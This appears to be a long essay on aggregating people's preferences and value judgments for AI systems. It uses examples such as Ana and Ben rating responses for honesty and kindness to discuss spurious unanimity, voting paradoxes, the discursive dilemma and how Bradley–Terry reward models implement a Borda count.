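Ana and Ben both prefer X to Y, by 6.8 to 6. A developer who averages their weights and scores separately gets 5 for X and chooses Y. Ana likes X because she finds it honest, and Ben likes it because he finds it kind. They disagree about which value matters more and about which one X satisfies.

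Covariance, which explained the gaps in earlier examples, gives the general rule. Let *w*ᵢₖ be person *i*'s weight on value *k*, let *s*ᵢₖ be that person's score, and let everyone have the same person weight. For any value, the average of the products *w*ᵢₖ*s*ᵢₖ across people equals the average weight times the average score, plus the covariance of weights and scores. Adding up the values gives

person-first result − result from separate averages = Σₖ Covᵢ(*w*ᵢₖ, *s*ᵢₖ).

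Ana's weight on honesty is 0.3 above average and her honesty score is 3 above average, while Ben's are 0.3 and 3 below. Both products are 0.9, so the covariance is 0.9. The covariance for kindness is also 0.9, and the two add up to 1.8, the difference between 6.8 and 5. Y has no gap because everyone gives it the same scores.

The formula also applies to the duel, with probabilities in place of weights and utilities in place of scores. The men's average utility is −2 whichever man wins, so averaging probabilities and utilities separately gives the duel −2. The covariance is 0.35 × 3 = 1.05 for each outcome, or 2.1 in total, and adding it gives the 0.1 that each man expects.

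Strict marking cannot produce a gap by itself. If Ben takes a point off every score he gives, the covariance between weights and scores falls for one value and rises by the same amount for the other, because each person's weights add up to 1. With two values, the gap equals the covariance between people's weights on honesty and their honesty scores minus their kindness scores. It is positive if people who care more about honesty tend to find the response more honest than kind.

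A developer might ask one panel how much each value matters and a second panel how well each response does. The developer would then have the average weights and average scores, but couldn't match a person's weights to their scores, and so couldn't calculate the covariance. In this example, the developer would choose Y without any sign that everyone preferred X.

### Pooling scores in proportion to weights

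The developer can avoid this by giving Ana more say over the honesty score and Ben more say over the kindness score. The group's weight on each value is the average of people's weights. Its score on each value is an average of people's scores, with each person counted in proportion to their weight on that value. The honesty score for X becomes (0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 2)/(0.8 + 0.2) = 6.8. The kindness score is also 6.8, so X gets 6.8 overall and beats Y.

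| How the group treats weights and scores | X | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Averages both separately | 5 | Y |
| Averages scores, keeps personal weights | 5 | Y |
| Averages weights, keeps personal scores | 5 | Y |
| Averages weights, pools scores in proportion to them | 6.8 | X |

As the middle rows show, averaging either the weights or the scores alone removes the covariance. For instance, if Ana and Ben replace their own scores with the averages, each gets 5 for X whatever their weights are. Letting everyone keep their own priorities therefore doesn't preserve their agreement on X.

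Baucells and Sarin (2002), in *Group Decisions with Multiple Criteria*, derive weight-proportional pooling from a stronger form of the Pareto principle, which also applies when two separate subgroups agree. They want to help committees reach decisions, for example when a marketing department and a research department disagree about when to launch a product. If both departments have additive utilities, a compromise on the weight of a single attribute can determine everything else. Suppose Ana and Ben agree that the group's weight on honesty should be 0.65. Ana's person weight must then be 0.75, as in the example with the blunt and gentle responses. This also fixes the group's weight on kindness and how much each person counts toward each pooled score, so they can't lean toward Ana on honesty and make up for it by leaning toward Ben on kindness. If people compromise on each weight separately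 and the results are inconsistent, the group can reject an option that both of them prefer.

Weight-proportional pooling resembles a way out of the impossibility that Mongin examines. The theorem assumes that an outcome has the same utility in every state, which is often unrealistic. For example, money may be worth less to someone in a state where they have died. If utilities can depend on the state without restriction, the group can multiply each person's probability for a state by their utility in it and add up the products. The result satisfies every version of the Pareto principle. Weight-proportional pooling does a similar calculation, with values in place of states and weights in place of probabilities. In the example, honesty contributes the average of Ana's 0.8 × 8 and Ben's 0.2 × 2, which is 3.4, and kindness contributes another 3.4.

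Mongin doesn't consider this a real solution, because we can no longer infer people's probabilities from their choices. One can raise a state's probability and shrink the utilities in that state to compensate, without changing any choice. The group's honesty score for X has the same problem. A contribution of 3.4 could come from a weight of 0.5 and a score of 6.8, or from a weight of 0.4 and a score of 8.5. The group's score can also change when nobody has changed their mind about the response. It falls from 6.8 to 3.2 if Ana and Ben exchange weights but keep their scores.

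Economists have tried to recover the probabilities by asking what people would prefer if they held other specified probabilities. Mongin shows that much of the impossibility returns if the group must also respect unanimity in these hypothetical preferences. With two people, under the weak Pareto principle and minimal agreement, for each state the group must use one person's probability unless the two people's utilities are equivalent in that state. *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities* also finds that two Bayesians can reach a Paretian compromise only under very restrictive conditions, even when their utilities depend on the state.

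The problem returns if the developer asks Ana and Ben to imagine that honesty and kindness matter equally. Each then gives X a 5 and prefers Y. But if the group keeps its pooled scores of 6.8 on both values, it still prefers X, so it disagrees with both of them on the hypothetical question even though it agreed with them on the real one.

### Value weights are not probabilities

Under Savage's axioms, one can learn how likely Ana thinks an event is by offering her bets on it. Her weight on a value, however, has meaning only relative to what counts as best and worst on each value. As Baucells and Sarin define it, a weight of 0.8 on honesty means that Ana is indifferent between two prospects. One is a response with the best possible honesty and the worst possible kindness. The other is a gamble with an 80 percent chance of a response that is best on both values and a 20 percent chance of one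 that is worst on both. If the developer changes what counts as the best or worst kindness, Ana's weight on honesty changes too.

So the design of a rating form can affect the group's priorities. Suppose the form asks for kindness scores out of 5 instead of 10. To keep their rankings of responses the same, Ana and Ben must double their kindness weights relative to their honesty weights. If each person's weights must still add up to 1, Ana's become 0.67 for honesty and 0.33 for kindness, and Ben's become 0.11 for honesty and 0.89 for kindness. The average honesty weight falls from 0.5 to 0.39. But kindness scores are now half as large, so 0.39 is equivalent to 0.56 on the old scale, and honesty has gained influence although neither person's priorities have changed.

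Mongin's theorem therefore doesn't fully carry over to values, because it requires probabilities that have a meaning of their own and utilities that are the same in every state. A group that combines values can always add up each person's weights times their scores, which gives a weighted sum that respects unanimity. Hylland and Zeckhauser's result is the closer parallel, because a group that averages weights without looking at scores, and scores without looking at weights, can end up opposing a preference that everyone shares.

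The analogy also depends on what kind of judgment people's scores express. Mongin distinguishes normative judgments, on which people are sovereign under the Pareto principle, from factual judgments, which are open to evidence and criticism. A rating for honesty may contain both kinds.

Suppose X quotes a market figure that Ana believes and Ben thinks is invented, so Ana gives X 8 for honesty and Ben gives it 2. If the figure turns out to be invented and Ana lowers her score to 2, her overall score for X falls to 2 and she prefers Y. If the figure is genuine and Ben raises his score to 8, both still prefer X, and the separate averages now favor X too, by 6.5 to 6. The developer should therefore check the figure. Pooling scores in proportion to weights can't replace this check, because caring more about honesty doesn't make Ana better at spotting invented figures.

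Their disagreement about kindness may be different. Ana finds X's tone cold, while Ben finds it warm. Both could be right, because people react differently to the same words. An average of 5 would not describe either reaction. In this case the personal scores should be left as they are, and there is good reason to keep each person's scores together with their weights.

Mongin warns that this distinction is hard to apply, because judgments about outcomes also depend on facts. People think a hole in the ozone layer is bad because of what scientists have found about it. Ben's view that X is kind may likewise depend on a belief that encouragement will help the user.

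### Whether agreement needs shared reasons

Mongin calls agreement like Ana's and Ben's spurious unanimity. His argument against respecting it, in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin 2015, written in 1997), starts from the claim that whoever chooses for a group needs reasons for the choice. A preference alone is not enough, since someone's preference for reading over exercise doesn't show that they should read instead of exercising. The Pareto principle doesn't allow the person choosing to bring in their own reasons, so the reasons have to come from the group's members. If the members' reasons conflict, choosing between them requires a further principle. The agreement therefore obliges the group neither to accept the option nor to reject it.

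Mongin's main example is a bridge between a poor country and a richer, rapidly changing neighbor. Some people in the poor country want the bridge because they expect it to end a backward way of life. The others want it because they expect it to make life only a little more convenient and leave their traditions intact. Mongin holds that an international organization should give no weight to this agreement when deciding whether to pay for the bridge.

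In a second version, everyone knows for certain that the bridge will end the traditional way of life and make poor people's lives more convenient. Mongin's "cynics" welcome the first effect and dislike the second, while the "sentimentalists" do the reverse. Each group thinks the effect it likes outweighs the other, so both support the bridge. Suppose each group scores the effect it likes +1 and the other −1, and puts three quarters of the weight on the one it likes. Each then rates the bridge at +0.5, but averaging the scores and the weights separately gives it 0. Mongin thinks this agreement should not count either.

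The second version of the bridge example is much closer to Ana and Ben's case, but the argument is weaker there. In the duel, at least one man is badly mistaken about his chances, and in the first version of the bridge example, one side will end up disappointed. When nothing is uncertain, nobody has to be disappointed. Ana and Ben can both read X, explain their reasons to each other and still want it. X would give Ana a response she finds honest and Ben one he finds kind. Choosing Y would give them both a response they like less, only because their reasons for wanting X differ.

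One can also doubt that people ever share all their reasons. Mongin reports a related objection from Broome and from Matthias Hild, Richard Jeffrey and Mathias Risse, who criticize economists for rejecting the Pareto principle under uncertainty but accepting it once the outcome is known. They argue that no outcome is final, because every outcome leads to further uncertain ones. Mongin finds the objection powerful and concludes that the Pareto principle is also doubtful when outcomes are certain. But one could instead conclude that agreement on what to do should be enough, because hardly any agreement would count if people had to share all their reasons.

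The case for following agreement also depends on what people have agreed to. Mongin separates the Pareto principle from democratic sovereignty, the principle that citizens' decisions are binding. If everyone votes for the same candidate, the result is legitimate even if some voted tactically and preferred someone else. If Ana and Ben decide together to use an assistant that gives responses like X, they can claim this authority for their choice. Raters who fill in forms for millions of other users have a weaker claim, because they report preferences and don't make a joint decision for those users.

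### Limits on the Pareto principle

Many economists want to keep the Pareto principle where people agree for the same reasons. Gilboa and colleagues apply it only to options for which everyone agrees on the probability of each outcome. Their condition requires the group to be indifferent between two such options if every member is. It doesn't apply to the duel, because the men disagree about who will win.

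Gilboa and colleagues prove that this condition holds exactly when the group's utilities are a linear combination of people's utilities and its probabilities are a linear combination of people's probabilities. The result for probabilities is surprising because the condition applies only to cases where people already agree. Suppose everyone gives an event a probability of one half. Everyone is then indifferent between betting on it and betting against it, so the group must be indifferent too and must also give the event a probability of one half. The proof extends this argument to events on which people disagree. The theorem puts few limits on the weights and allows dictatorship, but stronger conditions can make all the weights positive.

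The counterpart for values would apply the Pareto principle only to responses whose scores everyone agrees on. When people share the same scores, Harsanyi's theorem already leads to averaging their value weights. Since Ana and Ben score X differently, the restricted principle would let the group choose Y.

*Utilitarian Aggregation with Heterogeneous Beliefs* proposes a condition that counts unanimity only under beliefs that society can consider reasonable. This condition, too, is equivalent to combining beliefs and utilities separately. A related test for X is whether Ana and Ben would still agree if they exchanged scores. With her own weights and Ben's scores, Ana gives X 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 8 = 3.2, and Ben gets the same result with Ana's scores. Both then prefer Y, so their agreement on X fails the test.

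Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, find that spurious unanimity can arise even among people with the same beliefs, if those beliefs are imprecise. In their example, there are two possible states, and two politicians think that the probability of the first is anywhere from 20 to 80 percent. In that state, a reform gives one of them 30 and the other −70. In the second state, the payoffs are reversed. The status quo gives both of them 0. Neither can say that the status quo is at least as good as the reform, because each finds the reform better at one end of the range. Yet a group that averages their utilities must prefer the status quo, because the reform's average payoff is −20 in both states. Kurata and Nakamura prove that requiring the group to respect this kind of shared hesitation usually leads to dictatorship over tastes. They avoid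 this by applying the requirement only where people's tastes agree.

Uncertainty about value weights can have the same effect. Suppose Ana and Ben both think that honesty should get somewhere between 20 and 80 percent of the weight, and they disagree only about how well X does. Each person's overall score for X then ranges from 3.2 to 6.8, so neither can say that Y, which scores 6, is at least as good. Yet their scores for X average 5 on both values, so Y wins under any weights.

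### What each person knows

Agreement on probabilities can also mislead. In an example from Mongin, two people each draw a ball from an urn that contains a few white balls and many black ones, and put it back. Each sees only their own ball. Suppose that 10 percent of the balls are white and that Ana and Ben both draw a white one. Each thinks the other's ball is probably black, so each gives a probability of only 0.1 that the two balls match. An observer who knows how the draws work can infer from these answers that both balls are white, and therefore that they certainly match.

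The restricted Pareto principle does not avoid this problem. Ana and Ben give the same probability, so the principle applies and forces the group to accept 0.1. Mongin and Pivato therefore object to averaging probabilities, since the group should try to work out what its members privately know. They call this kind of agreement "complementary ignorance," according to *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* (Pivato and Tchouante, 2024).

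The geometric average does give the right answer here if the group asks for the probability of every combination of draws. For each combination, it multiplies Ana's and Ben's probabilities and takes the square root, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

| Draws | Ana | Ben | Plain average | Geometric average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both white | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Only Ana's white | 0.9 | 0 | 0.45 | 0 |
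| Only Ben's white | 0 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Both black | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ana and Ben each know that their own ball isn't black. The geometric average keeps both pieces of information because a zero probability from either person rules out a combination. But if the group asks only whether the balls match, it loses this information, and the geometric average is also 0.1.

In *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, Dietrich (2021) defends geometric averages because of how groups should learn. In Dietrich's version of the duel, the second man doesn't mind dying, and he may have a better weapon. With plain averages, the group at first opposes the duel. Then everyone learns that he has no better weapon. If the group updates its earlier probabilities by Bayes' rule, it now favors the duel, with an expected utility of 0.08. If it averages the two men's updated probabilities instead, it still opposes the duel,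 at −0.19. So the group's decision depends on whether it averages before or after learning. With geometric averages of the probabilities, both methods give 0.01, and the group favors the duel.

Dietrich proves that, with at least three states, only one kind of continuous rule makes the group both maximize expected utility and update by Bayes' rule. The rule combines utilities linearly and probabilities geometrically. The proof uses a very weak Pareto condition, which applies only when people agree on the probabilities of all events. This restriction avoids what Dietrich calls indirectly spurious unanimity, where people agree on a probability but base it on conflicting beliefs.

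This doesn't justify taking geometric averages of value weights, because Ana's 80 percent on honesty isn't a prediction and Bayes' rule doesn't tell her how to revise it. But private information is still a problem for the factual part of people's scores. Suppose a response contains two invented figures. Ana notices one and Ben notices the other, so each takes off 4 points and gives the response 6 for honesty. Someone who had noticed both might give it 2. The average is 6, and because Ana and Ben agree, the developer can't tell from their scores that the response is worse than either of them thinks. The developer could show each rater the other's comments and ask them to score the response again. In the urn example too, Ana and Ben both realize that the balls match if they tell each other their probabilities.

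Pivato and Tchouante conclude that one theorem shouldn't settle both how to combine utilities and how to combine beliefs, because the first problem is ethical and the second is about evidence. Their first axiom applies the Pareto principle to events whose probabilities people nearly agree on, even if their other beliefs differ widely. For instance, two people who disagree about tomorrow's temperature may still think a digit far down its decimal expansion is about equally likely to be a 3 or a 7. This axiom makes the group's utility a weighted sum of people's utilities without restricting the group's beliefs. A second axiom concerns options with only two possible outcomes, when everyone ranks those outcomes the same way. For ordinary Bayesians, it makes the group's probabilities a weighted average of people's probabilities. A group that adopts the second axiom will get the urn wrong again,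 but it can accept the first axiom without the second.

A developer could treat honesty scores similarly, by checking the factual claims first and leaving the value weights to the users. This requires knowing why people prefer a response. *Spurious unanimity revisited* argues that preferences alone may reveal this, as long as the group considers more than one pair of options at a time. Ana and Ben's shared choice of X over Y doesn't show that their priorities conflict. But they agree on the scores of the earlier blunt and gentle responses, so if the developer also asks about those, the conflict will show when Ana chooses the blunt one and Ben the gentle one.

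## When people vote yes or no on each value

In the conflicts so far, the group combined scores, which requires knowing how Ana's points compare with Ben's. A group can avoid that comparison by voting. Each cell of the judgment table then holds a yes or a no, every vote counts the same, and the majority wins. The two orders can still disagree, even if the group uses majority rule for both steps.

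### A majority for each principle and against all three

Suppose five people vote on three principles for an AI assistant. The votes follow an example in *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer, 2025), which doesn't name the issues.

| | Point out errors unasked | Soften bad news | Keep answers short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | Yes | No | No |
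| Voter 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Voter 3 | No | No | Yes |
| Voter 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Voter 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Issue-wise majority is the package made by taking the majority's side on each issue separately. Here it contains all three principles, since each passes by 3 votes to 2. But voters 1, 2 and 3 each disagree with two of the three. If people prefer the package that matches their views on more issues, these three voters prefer the opposite package, in which every principle is rejected, and that package wins by 3 votes to 2. The value-first order therefore leads to adopting all three principles, while a person-first vote between the two packages leads to rejecting them all.

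This is Anscombe's paradox, which the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe described in 1976. The package made up of the majority's choice on each issue loses a vote against its opposite. Ostrogorski's paradox is more general, because the package that beats the majority package need not be its opposite. Suppose all five voters also want the assistant to admit uncertainty. Voters 1, 2 and 3 now agree with the majority package on two of the four issues, so they abstain when it faces its opposite, and it wins by 2 votes to 0. But it still loses by 3 votes to 2 to a package that contains only the principle about uncertainty.

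Moisei Ostrogorski complained in 1912 that some people vote for a party because of one measure and others because of another, so nobody can tell which measures have majority support. *Two-stage discrete aggregation* (Nermuth, 1992) gives an example in which 60 percent of voters agree with the Red party on two issues out of three, and the rest agree with the Black party on all three. The Reds win the election, although on each issue 60 percent of voters support the Black position. The Red majority resembles Mongin's spurious unanimity, in which everyone agrees but for different reasons, except that only a majority agrees here.

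A committee that kept accepting new proposals could end up back where it started. If the assistant starts with none of the three principles in the table, a majority will vote to add the one about errors, then the one about bad news, then the one about short answers. But a majority also prefers having no principles to having all three. Social choice theorists call a package that loses to no other a Condorcet winner, and this example has none. When everyone weights the issues alike, only an issue-wise majority can be a Condorcet winner, because a majority would vote to change any other package on at least one issue.

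### Why using the same rule twice is not enough

Majority rule, unlike the plain average and the minimum, rounds each intermediate result to yes or no, which discards how close the vote was. In the table, the person-first order discards the single yes from each of voters 1, 2 and 3, while the value-first order discards the two no votes on each principle.

Finer grades don't solve the problem if the group still rounds them. Nermuth describes two students who each take four exams in each of five subjects, with grades from 1, the best, to 5. The school averages and rounds the grades in each subject, then averages and rounds the subject grades. The male student has six 1s, ten 2s and four 3s, while the female student has thirteen 1s, five 2s and two 3s. Yet he gets an overall grade of 1 and she gets a 2. Averaging all twenty grades at once gives 1.9 for him and 1.45 for her, which round to 2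 and 1. A developer who rounds raters' overall judgments to whole stars before combining them could make the same mistake.

Nermuth proves that this is hard to avoid for any finite, ordered list of grades. The theorem covers rules that treat all inputs alike, never give a lower result when an input rises, and return the shared grade when all inputs agree. If a group applies such rules in two steps, the result can depend on how it divides the data, unless the rules ignore how common each grade is. With yes-or-no votes, the only exceptions are again the minimum, where a single no always blocks a yes, and the maximum, where a single yes always suffices.

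A group can escape the theorem by recording the percentage of people who voted yes on each value and averaging the percentages. But it then has to assume that Ana's yes on honesty counts as much as Ben's yes on kindness, and voting was supposed to avoid that kind of comparison.

### When some principles matter more

Baharav and colleagues also let people give the issues different weights. If everyone uses the same weights, there is always a package that agrees with the issue-wise majority on issues carrying more than half of the total weight and does not lose to its own opposite. In the table, dropping the principle about short answers gives such a package. Everyone except voter 3 agrees with it on two of the three issues, so it beats its opposite by 4 votes to 1. It still loses to the full package by 3 votes to 2.

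This guarantee fails when people weight the issues differently, even if they use only two different sets of weights. Baharav and colleagues count each person's vote on an issue in proportion to the weight that person gives the issue. Suppose nine people vote on an honesty principle and a kindness principle.

| Voters | Weight on honesty | Honesty principle | Kindness principle |
|---|---|---|---|
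| 4 people | 95% | Yes | Yes |
| 5 people | 70% | No | Yes |

The honesty principle gets a weight of 4 × 0.95 = 3.8 in favor and 5 × 0.7 = 3.5 against, so the issue-wise majority includes both principles. But five of the nine people care more about honesty than kindness and oppose the honesty principle, so they will vote against any package that contains it. Only packages without the honesty principle can win a majority, even though honesty carries 81 percent of the average weight. In larger groups with a closer split, this share can get arbitrarily close to 100 percent.

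Counting each person as one vote would reject the honesty principle by 5 votes to 4 and avoid the problem here. It isn't a general solution, because Anscombe's paradox still occurs in the first table, where everyone has the same weights.

The gap can get this large only if one issue dominates. In a vote between any package and its opposite, at least one of them doesn't lose, so the group can look for a pair in which each package matches the issue-wise majority on about half of the average weight. If no issue has more than 5 percent of the average weight, some package that doesn't lose to its opposite differs from the issue-wise majority on at most 52.5 percent of the weight. That is still a weak guarantee for a developer who wants to follow the majority on most of what people care about.

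### Checking whether the majority package is safe

In 1983, the mathematician Carl Wagner showed that Anscombe's paradox cannot occur if the majorities on the issues average at least three quarters. When the paradox does occur, more than half of the people disagree with the majority on at least half of the issues, so more than a quarter of all the votes are against the majority. In the first table, 40 percent of the votes are against the majority.

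Baharav and colleagues extend this rule to both shared and personal weights. They also prove that, with shared weights, a majority of at least three quarters on every issue rules out Ostrogorski's paradox too. With shared weights, the developer can check either condition from the totals for each issue, even if a different panel voted on each one.

Another safeguard is the single-switch condition. It holds if the issues can be ordered, with some rephrased as their opposites if necessary, so that each person's yes votes form an unbroken run from one end. Suppose people vote on whether the assistant should point out serious errors, minor errors and questionable matters of taste. The condition holds if everyone accepts these in order up to some point and rejects the rest. When the condition holds and people share the same set of weights, the issue-wise majority is a Condorcet winner.

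A computer can test for this condition in time proportional to the size of the table. In the example, the first four voters' votes are enough to violate it. Baharav and colleagues prove that the condition becomes very unlikely in random tables as the numbers of people and issues grow, so it is most useful when a single underlying disagreement explains most of the votes. With personal weights, even a single-switch table may not have this guarantee.

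Without a safeguard, it can be very hard to find out whether any package is a Condorcet winner. Baharav and colleagues prove that the problem is co-NP-hard, even with equal weights and an odd number of voters. No method can therefore solve it efficiently for every table unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt. This worst-case result applies as tables grow. With twelve principles, a computer can easily check all 4,096 packages, but sixty principles allow more than a quintillion. The difficulty also protects the majority package, because an opponent may be unable to find a package that would defeat it.

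### Voting on the reasons or on the result

In these examples, people may accept any combination of principles, but in other cases the answers to some questions determine the answer to another. Grandi (2018), in *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory*, gives the example of three judges deciding whether someone is liable for breach of contract. The person is liable only if there was a valid contract and they broke it.

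| | Valid contract | Broke it | Liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every judge is consistent, but the majority's answers contradict each other. This is the discursive dilemma, also known as the doctrinal paradox. The court can vote on the premises and infer that the person is liable, or vote directly on the conclusion and find that the person is not.

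The same thing happens if a response is acceptable only when it is both honest and kind. Suppose Ana finds response X honest but unkind, Ben finds it kind but dishonest, and Chloe finds it both honest and kind. Two of the three raters consider X honest and two consider it kind, but only Chloe considers it acceptable. Voting on the premises (whether X is honest and whether it is kind) is a value-first procedure, and voting on the conclusion (whether X is acceptable) is a person-first one.

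Pigozzi (2006), in *Two aggregation paradoxes in social decision making*, argues that the discursive dilemma and Ostrogorski's paradox have a similar structure but differ in an important way. The group's answers are logically inconsistent in the discursive dilemma, while the result in Ostrogorski's paradox depends on the level at which the group combines its votes. Pigozzi shows that a method from artificial intelligence for merging sets of beliefs can handle both.

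Grandi describes both as cases where every person's answers satisfy some constraint but the group's do not. Majority voting is guaranteed to preserve a constraint exactly when the constraint can be broken down into conditions that each involve at most two questions. "If the response is kind, it must be honest" is such a condition. The rule that honesty and kindness together make a response acceptable involves three questions and can't be broken down further, so majority voting can violate it.

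### When everyone rejects the conclusion

Chloe accepted X, but voting on premises can also accept something that everybody rejects. *The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational* (Nehring, 2005) shows this with three judges. A defendant owes damages if and only if they had a duty of care, were negligent and caused the harm. Each judge rejects a different one of these premises and accepts the other two. Every premise therefore passes 2 to 1, and the court awards damages that all three judges oppose.

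A higher threshold can prevent this. If each of the three premises needs more than two thirds of the votes to pass, fewer than a third of the judges can have rejected each one that passes. So when all three pass, at least one judge must have accepted them all. With ten premises, each would need more than 90 percent of the votes.

This works because every premise is necessary. Nehring proves that if a response instead has to meet at least two of four criteria, any procedure that votes on each criterion separately can overrule a unanimous conclusion, unless one person decides every criterion. The same is true of any decision that depends on at least five criteria, none of them necessary or sufficient on its own. The theorem assumes that meeting another criterion never counts against a response, and that more yes votes on a criterion never change its result from yes to no.

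Giving each question to a different expert makes the problem worse. Suppose Ana decides whether X is honest and Ben decides whether it is kind. Both say yes, so the group accepts X, although Ana rejects it as unkind and Ben rejects it as dishonest. Nehring proves that this can happen whenever entirely separate groups decide two of the criteria. A developer who uses a separate panel for each value takes this risk.

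A group can protect unanimous conclusions by letting its answer to one question depend on votes about the others. Nehring considers a rule that, when the majority's answers conflict, chooses the consistent set whose least popular answer has the most support. In a case with seven judges, two change their minds about whether the defendant had a duty of care. The group then switches from finding negligence to denying it, which would be hard to explain to the defendant because no judge has changed their mind about negligence.

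Nehring argues that whether a unanimous conclusion should prevail depends on whose interests are at stake. Two investors consider a project that repays ten times its cost if two independent events both happen. One puts the events' probabilities at 90 and 10 percent, and the other at 10 and 90. Each thinks the chance of success is 9 percent and would refuse. If they average their probabilities for each event, they get 50 percent for both, which makes the chance of success 25 percent, and they invest.

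Nehring thinks their refusal should stand if they are investing their own money. But if they are trustees of a child's fund, only their judgments about the events matter, not their own preferences. The group may then be justified in investing even though both trustees would refuse. Raters who judge responses for other users are more like the trustees, at least when they disagree about facts.

### Which vote finds the truth

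If the questions have correct answers, we can ask whether voting on premises or voting on conclusions finds them more often. Bovens and Rabinowicz (2006) make this comparison in *Democratic answers to complex questions*. A shorter version, *Democracy and Argument*, sets out the model, which builds on Condorcet's jury theorem. The theorem applies when each voter is more likely to be right than wrong and the voters' errors are independent. A majority is then more likely to be right than any one voter, and its chance of being right approaches 100 percent as the group grows.

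Suppose a response is acceptable only if it is both honest and kind, and that half of all responses are honest and half are kind, independently of each other. Each rater judges each value correctly 60 percent of the time. The model then gives these chances of a correct decision.

| | 3 raters | 101 raters |
|---|---|---|
| Vote on premises | 71% | 98% |
| Vote on conclusion | 73% | 75% |

When 101 raters vote on the conclusion, the majority rejects nearly every response. A rater recognizes an acceptable response only by judging both values correctly, which has a probability of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so a majority almost never accepts one. The procedure is right three quarters of the time only because three quarters of the responses are unacceptable.

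With three raters, voting on the conclusion does slightly better because it is more often right by mistake. For instance, a rater may reject a kind but dishonest response because they think it is honest but unkind. Bovens and Rabinowicz find that this advantage can matter when the group is small, the voters are not very competent and few options deserve to pass. If the group must also be right for the right reasons, voting on premises is always better. With three raters, voting on premises then has a 42 percent chance of success, and voting on the conclusion has a 30 percent chance.

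List (2005), in *The probability of inconsistencies in complex collective decisions*, identifies conditions under which the discursive dilemma becomes almost certain as a group grows, and others under which it disappears. List suggests that the dilemma is likely under plausible conditions. In the example, if a response really is honest and kind, 101 raters face the dilemma about 96 percent of the time. If each rater were right about each value 80 percent of the time, each would accept such a response with a probability of 0.64, and the dilemma would become rare in a large group.

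These results support voting on premises when the premises are factual, such as whether a response contains an invented figure. They do not show how much honesty should count against kindness. The jury theorem requires each voter to be more likely right than wrong, which is impossible if there is no fact about the right weights. If there is such a fact, we still need evidence that people are good at finding it. Bovens and Rabinowicz accept that sometimes a decision is right just because a legitimate procedure reached it, though they point out that people who lose a vote often think the group has made a mistake.

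The model also assumes that everyone draws the same conclusion from the same premises. Ana and Ben might agree that a response is honest but unkind and still disagree about whether to accept it, because Ana gives honesty more weight than Ben does. Voting on the premises can't settle this disagreement unless the group first chooses a rule for combining the values, which means deciding whose weights to use.

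### Adopting an AI's principles one at a time

A group that votes on principles for an AI, such as those in a written constitution, also has to choose the sequence of votes. In Nehring, Pivato and Puppe (2013), in *Unanimity Overruled*, each majority decision binds later ones, and this can override a view that everyone shares. Applied to AI, their example could involve three people who rank four values for an assistant:

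- Ana: honesty, brevity, kindness, privacy
- Ben: kindness, privacy, honesty, brevity
- Chloe: privacy, honesty, brevity, kindness

The group first votes to put brevity above kindness, then kindness above privacy, then privacy above honesty. Each proposal passes by 2 votes to 1. Together they put brevity above honesty, although all three people rank honesty above brevity. Nehring and colleagues prove that for rankings like these, the group can always avoid overriding a unanimous view by voting in a suitable sequence fixed in advance. For some other kinds of linked decisions, no sequence prevents the problem. Every sequence prevents it only if the logical constraints can be broken down into conditions that involve at most three issues each.

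The result can also depend on whether a group votes on a broad principle or on narrower versions of it. Suppose one person wants the assistant to give warnings at the start of an answer, another wants them at the end, and a third wants none. Each placement loses 2 to 1, but a proposal to include a warning somewhere passes 2 to 1. Bovens and Rabinowicz raise this as an unsolved problem for voting on premises. Whoever drafts the list of principles therefore has some control over the outcome.

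Voting on premises also gives people a reason to misreport their views. When Ana, Ben and Chloe vote separately on whether X is honest and whether it is kind, X passes although Ana thinks it is unkind. If Ana expects this, she can vote that X is dishonest, and X fails. In a vote on the conclusion, she could honestly vote against X. A developer who used the separate votes to train an AI to recognize honesty would then be training it on an answer Ana doesn't believe.

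## How reward models fix the order

Most AI developers train a reward model, and they rarely ask people to vote on principles one at a time. How they collect the data and fit the model to it determines the order in which they combine people and values.

| Design | Order | Across values | Across people | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled overall comparisons | Person-first | Each person's own unrecorded rule | Borda count | People's reasons |
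| Attribute ratings | Value-first | The developer's weighted sum | Average | Who gave which score |
| Group formulas over shared scores | Person-first | A power mean for each group | A penalty for missing each group's target | Disagreement about the scores |
| Personal weights over learned components | Person-first | A personal weighted sum | A vote | Strength of preference |
| Panels of AI judges | Either | Usually a weighted sum | Average, median or vote | Outlying scores, under a median or vote |
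| Written principles | Usually value-first | Whoever applies the text | Votes or ratings on each principle | Personal trade-offs |

### Overall comparisons

Ana and Ben each weigh honesty against kindness, using their own weights, before picking the better of two responses. Training then combines their choices, so the design is person-first, although the developer never learns anyone's weights or scores.

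The usual training formula, in which the chance of picking a response depends on the difference between two rewards, is the Bradley–Terry model. Halpern and colleagues set out a theorem about how it combines people who disagree. Take one prompt, and let *D*(*z*) be the probability that response *z* comes up as a candidate for comparison. Let *P*(*y* ≻ *z*) be the share of annotators who prefer *y* to *z*. The Borda score of *y* is

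*B*(*y*) = Σ_z *D*(*z*) *P*(*y* ≻ *z*),

which is the chance that a random annotator prefers *y* to a random candidate. According to the theorem, the best-fitting rewards rank responses exactly by their Borda scores. It assumes that the developer knows *P* for every pair, as if from unlimited data, that the model can give each response any reward regardless of the others, and that a finite best fit exists. People's choices don't have to follow the Bradley–Terry formula.

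The proof is short. At the best fit, changing a single reward can't improve the fit. This requires each response's predicted win rate to equal its actual one:

*B*(*y*) = Σ_z *D*(*z*) / (1 + e^(−(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*)))).

The right side rises with *r*(*y*) and doesn't otherwise depend on *y*, so a higher Borda score always means a higher reward.

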